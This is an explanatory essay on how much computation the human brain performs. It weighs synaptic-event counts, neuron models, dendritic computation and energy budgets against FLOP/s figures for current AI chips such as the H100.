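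Eric Drexler estimated the brain's performance without counting synapses, by comparing AI systems with the parts of the brain that do similar work. A speech recognition system used about 10^9 FLOP/s, and he assumed that the same task occupies at least 0.1 percent of the brain, which gives at most about 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Translation, at 10^11 FLOP/s and 1 percent of the brain, gave 10^13 FLOP/s. According to AI Impacts, he concluded from several such comparisons that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity.

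At 10^14 arrivals per second, Drexler's figures correspond to 0.01 to 10 FLOPs per arrival. These figures are only weak evidence against the higher estimates, because nobody knows what share of the brain a task uses, and a narrow system may not do everything the corresponding brain region does.

A simulation has to reproduce the brain's internal activity as well as its performance, and the computation required depends on the level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute gives 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of populations of neurons, 10^18 for a network of spiking neurons, 10^22 for detailed electrical activity and 10^43 for the random behaviour of single molecules. These estimates count updates at fixed time steps instead of spikes arriving at synapses, so the energy limit on synaptic events doesn't cap them.

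Even the estimate for spiking neurons is uncertain. Carlsmith points out that its inputs (10^15 connections, 10 FLOPs for each and 1,000 time steps per second) multiply to 10^19 FLOP per second rather than the stated 10^18.

The minimum FLOP/s needed to do the brain's work might be far lower than either of the other figures. Multiplying two large numbers mentally takes an enormous number of spikes, but a computer can do it with one FLOP. The brain is also restricted to methods that suit slow, parallel hardware, so an algorithm with 1,000 sequential steps could be too slow for neurons even if it runs quickly on a chip.

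Byrnes gives the example of calculating a sine. A programmer who has only two clock cycles has to store a huge table of answers, while one who has 200 can calculate the result with almost no memory. The brain may likewise use many synapses to save time, in which case counting them would overstate the computation a faster machine needs. But Paul Christiano, another adviser on Carlsmith's project, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and use most of its resources. If he is right, the brain's own computation is a better guide to the minimum computation needed.

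AI Impacts instead converts arrivals into FLOP/s using the ratio of communication to arithmetic in computers. A small group of supercomputers had about 1.7 billion traversed edges per second for each trillion FLOP/s. If each arrival traverses one edge, that is about 590 FLOPs per arrival, or roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. But the ratio reflects how people build supercomputers, and a brain could do much less arithmetic for the same amount of communication.

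### Brains and current chips

NVIDIA's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers, and draws up to 700 watts. Its successor, the B200, roughly doubles both speeds and draws about 1,000 watts. At one FLOP per arrival and 10^14 arrivals per second, a single H100 would have at least ten times the brain's arithmetic speed. At 100 FLOPs per arrival and 10^15 arrivals per second, matching the brain would take 100 H100s using 16-bit numbers, or 50 using 8-bit numbers.

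The energy comparison depends on the same choice. If the brain performs 10^14 operations per second on 20 watts, it performs 5 × 10^12 operations per joule, less than twice as many as an H100 at its peak 8-bit rate. At 10^15 operations per second, the brain is about 18 times as efficient as the chip, and at 10^17 it is about 1,800 times as efficient.

A machine needs memory as well as arithmetic speed. Storing 10^14 synaptic weights at one byte each takes 100 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 1,250 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. The roadmap's spiking network has ten times as many connections and uses eight bytes for each, so it needs 8,000 terabytes, which would fill 100,000 H100s. According to Carlsmith, Eugene Izhikevich couldn't store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights for a large brain simulation, so he had to regenerate the network's anatomy at every time step.

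Cannell accepts that memory is a tighter limit than arithmetic. He estimates that a brain-sized network would need about 1,000 GPUs, which would draw a megawatt in total and could run about 1,000 copies of the network at once. Each copy would use a kilowatt, about 100 times the 10 watts he allows for the brain, even though the two look almost equally efficient when he compares arithmetic alone.

Writers on AI were still using FLOP/s figures for the brain in 2026. Planned Obsolescence used 10^15 FLOP/s for a ten-year-old's brain, which works out to ten FLOPs per spike arrival if 10^14 spikes reach synapses each second. At one FLOP per arrival, the estimate would be 10^14 FLOP/s, and at 100 it would be 10^16.

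## Computation that a count of synaptic events leaves out

Multiplying spike arrivals by FLOPs per arrival assumes that a synapse needs no arithmetic between spikes. Carlsmith calls this the "sparse FLOPs assumption". At Lennie's average rate of 0.16 Hz, a program that runs in one-millisecond steps goes through about 6,250 steps for each arrival at a synapse. A count of arrivals also leaves out the computation that combines a neuron's inputs in its dendrites and determines whether it fires.

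### Synapses between spikes

A simulation that updates every synapse every millisecond makes 1,000 updates per synapse per second. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that is 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second. This number doesn't depend on how often the neurons fire, so the energy ceiling doesn't limit it. Even the bottom of the range is about 100 times the whole-brain ceiling on arrivals.

Whether a program has to make all these updates depends on what happens at a synapse between spikes. If the synapse's weight stays constant, an event-driven simulation can ignore the synapse until the next spike arrives. If the last spike's effect fades exponentially, the program can store the time of that spike and later multiply the old value by e^(−t/τ), where t is the time since the spike and τ sets how fast the effect fades. This single calculation replaces thousands of steps and gives the same answer.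 Carlsmith cites a 2009 simulation by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues that updated its neurons at every step but its synapses only when spikes arrived.

The shortcut fails when a synapse depends on something the program can't predict. The current through NMDA receptors, for example, depends on the voltage of the surrounding dendrite, which neighbouring synapses keep changing. The program then has to update the synapse step by step for the tens of milliseconds that the current lasts. If the current lasts 50 milliseconds, each arrival needs 50 updates, at one per millisecond, instead of 6,250. The cortex's 5 × 10^13 arrivals per second would then take 2.5 × 10^15 updates. This number grows with the number of arrivals, so the energy budget limits it as well.

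Learning is harder to simplify because some learning rules track several quantities at each synapse that keep changing long after a spike. If these quantities affect one another, there may be no formula for their later values that avoids computing the steps in between. A rule that needed ten FLOPs at every synapse in every millisecond would take 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/s. Carlsmith sees requirements of this kind as the most obvious way learning could need much more computation than he allows.

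Hardware can also do work that the calculation doesn't need. In a paper Carlsmith quotes, the chipmaker Cerebras says that half to nearly all of the numbers that deep learning systems multiply are often zeros. A chip that multiplies them anyway performs many more FLOPs than a count that skips the zeros. Carlsmith treats this as an engineering problem, but a chip's peak speed can therefore overstate how large a spiking network it could run.

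### Deciding when to fire

A typical model updates neurons about as many times per second, in total, as spikes arrive at synapses. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, thought the neurons' own calculations would be "in the noise". The brain does have 1,000 to 10,000 times as many synapses as neurons, but the model updates each neuron 1,000 times a second, while each synapse receives only 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. With 10^11 neurons, that makes 10^14 neuron updates per second, in the middle of Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^15 spike arrivals.

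The total then depends on how much arithmetic each update takes. The simplest unit in Carlsmith's comparison is the ReLU of artificial neural networks, which outputs its summed input if positive and zero otherwise. Izhikevich's model uses two equations and reproduces many firing patterns of real neurons, such as firing that gradually slows during a steady input. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which simulates the ion currents, is the most detailed of the three.

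| Model of each neuron | FLOPs per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 ms | 1.3 × 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, without dendrites | 120 | 0.1 ms | 1.2 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith therefore allows 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for firing decisions, the same range as for synaptic transmission. He considers Izhikevich's model a reasonable default and thinks a Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron is probably more than the brain's tasks require.

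Some of the evidence for simple models is good. A model by Brette and Gerstner predicted 96 percent of the spikes of a more detailed model to within two milliseconds. Real neurons are harder to predict. In a review by Naud and Gerstner, simple models predicted 60 to 82 percent of the predictable spikes of pyramidal cells. But many of these tests bypass the dendrites by injecting current into the soma, so they measure only how well a model predicts the spikes which that current produces. It is also unclear how accurate a model has to be, because nobody knows what most neurons' spikes are for.

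The length of the time step matters as much as the choice of model. Some networks of simple neurons synchronise correctly only with steps of 0.001 milliseconds, which would multiply the total by 1,000. Paul Christiano suggested that a program could lower the total by collecting a neuron's inputs over many steps and then working out all its spikes for that period at once.

Sarpeshkar went further and counted a firing decision only when the neuron fires, at 1,200 FLOPs per spike. The energy budget would then limit firing decisions too. If the cortex used all its ATP for spikes, it could produce about 2.4 × 10^10 per second, so their firing decisions would take at most 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Updating the same neurons with Hodgkin–Huxley equations every 0.1 milliseconds would take 2.3 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The lower figure is probably too low, because a program also has to do some work to determine that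 a neuron won't fire.

### One neuron as a deep network

The models in the table all omit dendrites. They add up a neuron's inputs as if all arrived at the same point, which leaves out the interactions between neighbouring synapses that Kurzweil allowed for.

To measure how much this matters, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, trained artificial networks to imitate simulated neurons. Each network received the same input spikes as the simulated neuron and had to predict the neuron's voltage and output spikes, millisecond by millisecond. A network with a single hidden unit was enough to imitate a simple neuron without dendrites.

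A good fit to a detailed model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell from the rat's cortex, a large neuron with long, branching dendrites, required an artificial neural network with seven layers and 128 channels in each. The published version of *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021) gives a range of five to eight layers. NMDA receptors caused most of the difficulty. According to Carlsmith, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units could fit the model once they were removed.

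The seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiplications and 10 million additions for each millisecond of the neuron's activity, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, that is 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range for firing decisions. Lennie's figures imply that an average cortical neuron receives about 2,800 spikes per second, so the network performs roughly seven million FLOPs per incoming spike.

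Carlsmith didn't treat this as strong evidence for such a high total, partly because a more thorough search might find a smaller network. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) later presented a smaller one, the ELM, whose parts resemble those of a neuron. It has memory units that fade at different speeds, much as voltages and ion concentrations do, and a small network that combines the incoming spikes and updates the memory units. The seven-layer network has no such memory, so it has to work from a long window of past inputs.

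The ELM matched the seven-layer network's accuracy at predicting spikes with about 53,000 adjustable parameters instead of 10 million. A second version, which first adds up the inputs on each stretch of dendrite and passes on only the sums, needed 8,104. A still smaller one, with 45 branches, came close to the same accuracy with 5,329.

If a model uses each parameter once per millisecond, for one multiplication and one addition, the parameter counts convert roughly into FLOP/s. The figure for the detailed simulation is Carlsmith's own very loose estimate.

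| Model of the same layer 5 neuron | Parameters | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed simulation | – | 10^13 | 10^24 |
| Seven-layer network | 10 million | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 |
| ELM | 53,000 | 10^8 | 10^19 |
| ELM with branches | 8,104 | 1.6 × 10^7 | 1.6 × 10^18 |

Three years of work on one problem lowered the estimate by a factor of about 1,200. The new estimate is still more than ten times Carlsmith's upper figure for firing decisions, but it may fall again, since nobody has shown that 5,000 parameters is the minimum.

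The estimate could also rise. The small version works only if the program includes information about which synapses are neighbours, and its accuracy falls if synapses are assigned to branches at random. All these networks imitate a simulation with 1,278 inputs, while an average human cortical neuron has many thousands of synapses. The simulation may also leave out things that matter in a living cell.

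A network that can imitate a neuron can also do things the neuron can't. Carlsmith compares this to a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't do everything a supercomputer can. As a direct test, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed teaching a real layer 5 neuron a task that needs a deep network, such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that this would work. Spieler and colleagues trained a single ELM to add two spoken digits, but it had 186,000 parameters, over three times as many as an ELM needed to imitate the neuron. They warn against drawing conclusions about real neurons from its performance, partly because its training method is biologically implausible.

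### What a branching tree limits

Dario Amodei gave Carlsmith a reason to expect that dendrites add little arithmetic. In many models, each branch of a dendrite sums its inputs, applies a nonlinear function to the sum (one whose output isn't proportional to its input) and passes the result towards the soma. Because the branches form a tree, they can't apply more of these functions than there are inputs.

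Suppose that a neuron has 1,000 inputs, that each addition takes one FLOP and that each nonlinear function takes ten. Without dendrites, the neuron needs 1,000 FLOPs to add its inputs and ten to decide whether to fire, or 1,010 in total. Now divide the inputs among ten branches of 100:

10 branches × (100 + 10) + 10 to add the branches + 10 at the soma = 1,120 FLOPs

The ten branches add only 11 percent. Even if every input had its own branch, the total would be 12,010 FLOPs, about 12 times the original. The arithmetic grows much faster in a fully connected network, where every unit receives the output of every unit in the previous layer.

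The ELM results support part of this argument, because simple addition within each branch barely reduced the model's accuracy. But the model then feeds all the branch totals into one small network, where any branch can interact with any other, and it lost accuracy when Spieler and colleagues simplified that network, so a strict tree might not be enough. Spikes that travel from the soma back into the dendrites also let distant branches influence one another. At least one of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted, Shaul Druckmann, was not convinced by the argument.

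The argument that dendrites add little computation also holds only for a model that already processes every input at every time step. If the 1,000 inputs each receive one spike per second, about one spike arrives per millisecond, and an event-driven model uses one FLOP to process it. Calculating 100 branch functions in that millisecond would take another 1,000 FLOPs. To keep the added computation small, an event-driven model has to skip inactive branches.

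### Spikes inside the dendrites

Dendrites can also produce their own spikes, which a count of the neuron's output doesn't include. Moore, Ravassard and colleagues (2017) found in *Dynamics of cortical dendritic membrane potential and spikes in freely behaving rats* that these spikes were far more frequent than spikes at the soma.

Researchers implanted tetrodes, bundles of four fine electrodes, in the brains of nine rats. Occasionally a thin dendrite seemed to get caught between the tips, and glial cells grew around both and sealed them off. The tetrode could then measure the dendrite's voltage without piercing it, for up to four days while the rat moved about. This happened in only 25 recordings from 194 tetrodes. During deep sleep the dendrites fired 7.1 times a second, compared with 1.6 times for somas recorded nearby. While the rats explored, the dendrites fired ten times as often as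 the somas.

Dendritic spikes use energy, but Lennie's budget includes only one spread of voltage through the dendrites per spike at the soma. That spread takes about 1.4 × 10^8 ATP, or 6 percent of the spike's total energy. A tetrode records dendritic spikes at a single spot, but if the rest of the dendrites are as active as that spot, the total energy is the same whether each dendritic spike covers one branch or the whole tree. Five dendritic spikes at that spot for every spike at the soma would raise the total energy per somatic spike by 24 percent, and ten would raise it by 54 percent.

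The cortex could supply the energy for this only by sending fewer signals. If all its ATP went to spikes and synapses, the maximum rate of signals arriving at synapses would fall from about 4 × 10^14 per second to between 2.7 and 3.4 × 10^14, so the original figure is still an upper bound.

According to Carlsmith, Moore and colleagues suggested that dendritic spikes could dominate the energy use of neural tissue. By Lennie's figures, these spikes would use at most 39 percent of signalling energy. Their share would exceed half if each spike used about 1.6 times as much energy as he allows. This is possible because the recorded dendritic spikes lasted roughly six times as long as a spike at the soma and might let in more ions.

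Other experiments have found much less independent activity. In *Distinct types of dendritic Ca2+ spikes in CA3 pyramidal neurons*, Balind, Lükő and colleagues (2026) measured calcium in 34 hippocampal neurons while mice ran through virtual corridors. The dendrites were mostly active at the same time as the soma, though less consistently so further from it. The researchers report that earlier work in several cortical areas also found purely local signals to be relatively rare, and the review *The dendritic engram* reports the same of most calcium studies.

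This doesn't directly contradict the tetrode recordings, since calcium signals are slow and can miss brief sodium spikes. But the high rates come from 25 unusual recordings, so they are weak grounds for changing the energy budget. Rare dendritic spikes could still matter. In the simulated neuron of *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, they barely changed the voltage at the soma but strongly influenced when the neuron fired.

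Dendritic spikes hardly change the number of events either. If each of 45 branches fired ten times for every spike at the soma, there would be 450 dendritic spikes for every 17,500 synaptic arrivals. Dendritic spikes could add a lot of computation only if simulating each one took far more arithmetic than simulating a synaptic arrival.

### Energy use as a guide to computation

If dendrites or learning did most of the brain's computing, one might expect them to use most of its energy. Carlsmith finds this suggestive, because it would be odd for the part of a computer that did 99 percent of the processing to use less than half the power. He applies the idea to learning, using Lennie's breakdown of the cortex's energy use.

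He attributes 28 percent of the energy to neurons' resting potentials, 13 percent to reversing the ion flows caused by spikes and 13 percent to spiking itself. Ordinary signalling therefore uses 54 percent. Learning can use only part of the remaining 46 percent, so including it would less than double the total.

But Lennie lists 13 percent only once, as the energy used to reverse those ion flows. This brings ordinary signalling to 41 percent of the budget, or at most 43 percent with calcium and transmitter recycling. If learning used all the rest, the total would be 2.3 to 2.4 times the energy of signalling. Leaving out the 10 percent for the resting potentials of glia lowers that to between 2.1 and 2.2 times.

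The correction makes little difference to an estimate in powers of ten. Carlsmith's decision to count resting potentials as signalling matters more, because they account for most of the 41 percent. Without them, signalling takes 13 percent, and by the same reasoning learning could raise the total almost eightfold.

In practice, learning uses much less than all of the remaining energy, because cells also need energy to maintain their skeletons and membranes. Karbowski's low estimate of the energy needed to change synapses is more direct evidence that learning uses little energy.

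Learning algorithms give a separate reason to expect a factor of about two. Training an artificial network by gradient descent requires a backward pass that takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Carlsmith also cites work by Kaplanis and colleagues, who added 30 interacting variables to each synapse of a model and found that the model took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run. These results don't depend on assumptions about the brain's energy use, though they don't show how the brain learns.

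Glia and slower chemical signals also fall outside a count of synaptic events. Astrocytes can detect activity at a single synapse, and some respond within about 120 milliseconds, though many of their effects take seconds. Neurons release neuropeptides, larger molecules that drift to many cells, but it can take several hundred spikes to release one vesicle. Carlsmith expects these signals to add little computation because they are mostly slower, rarer or less precisely aimed than synaptic transmission. He doesn't regard that as proof, since a slow process can still be complicated.

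The comparison with a computer has a more basic weakness, which he acknowledges. A physical process that uses very little energy can take an enormous number of FLOPs to model. The layer 5 neuron is an example. An average human cortical neuron gets about 3 × 10^9 ATP molecules per second. It would need to do about seven FLOPs with each molecule to perform the seven-layer network's arithmetic, but it would have nearly 200 molecules for each FLOP of the smaller branched ELM. The detailed simulation and the branched ELM differ by a factor of about 600,000 in FLOP/s, although the neuron they model uses the same amount of energy in both cases.

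Energy use therefore can't show which of these models comes closest to the neuron's own computation. A bound on arrivals also doesn't limit all computation, because molecular or reversible processes could use far less energy per step. Even Landauer's limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit, is far below the energy of an arrival.

Several of Carlsmith's experts preferred to argue from how much information a neuron handles. If each of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses receives one spike per second, timed to the nearest millisecond, the neuron takes in 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second. It may send out only about ten bits per second. A small input and output don't guarantee that the calculation between them is fairly simple, though they could suggest it. Finding the two prime factors of RSA-240, a number of about 800 bits, took roughly 900 years of processor time. Neurons presumably don't factor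 large numbers, and Carlsmith thinks the argument may well be sound, but he knew of no way to turn it into a limit in FLOP/s.
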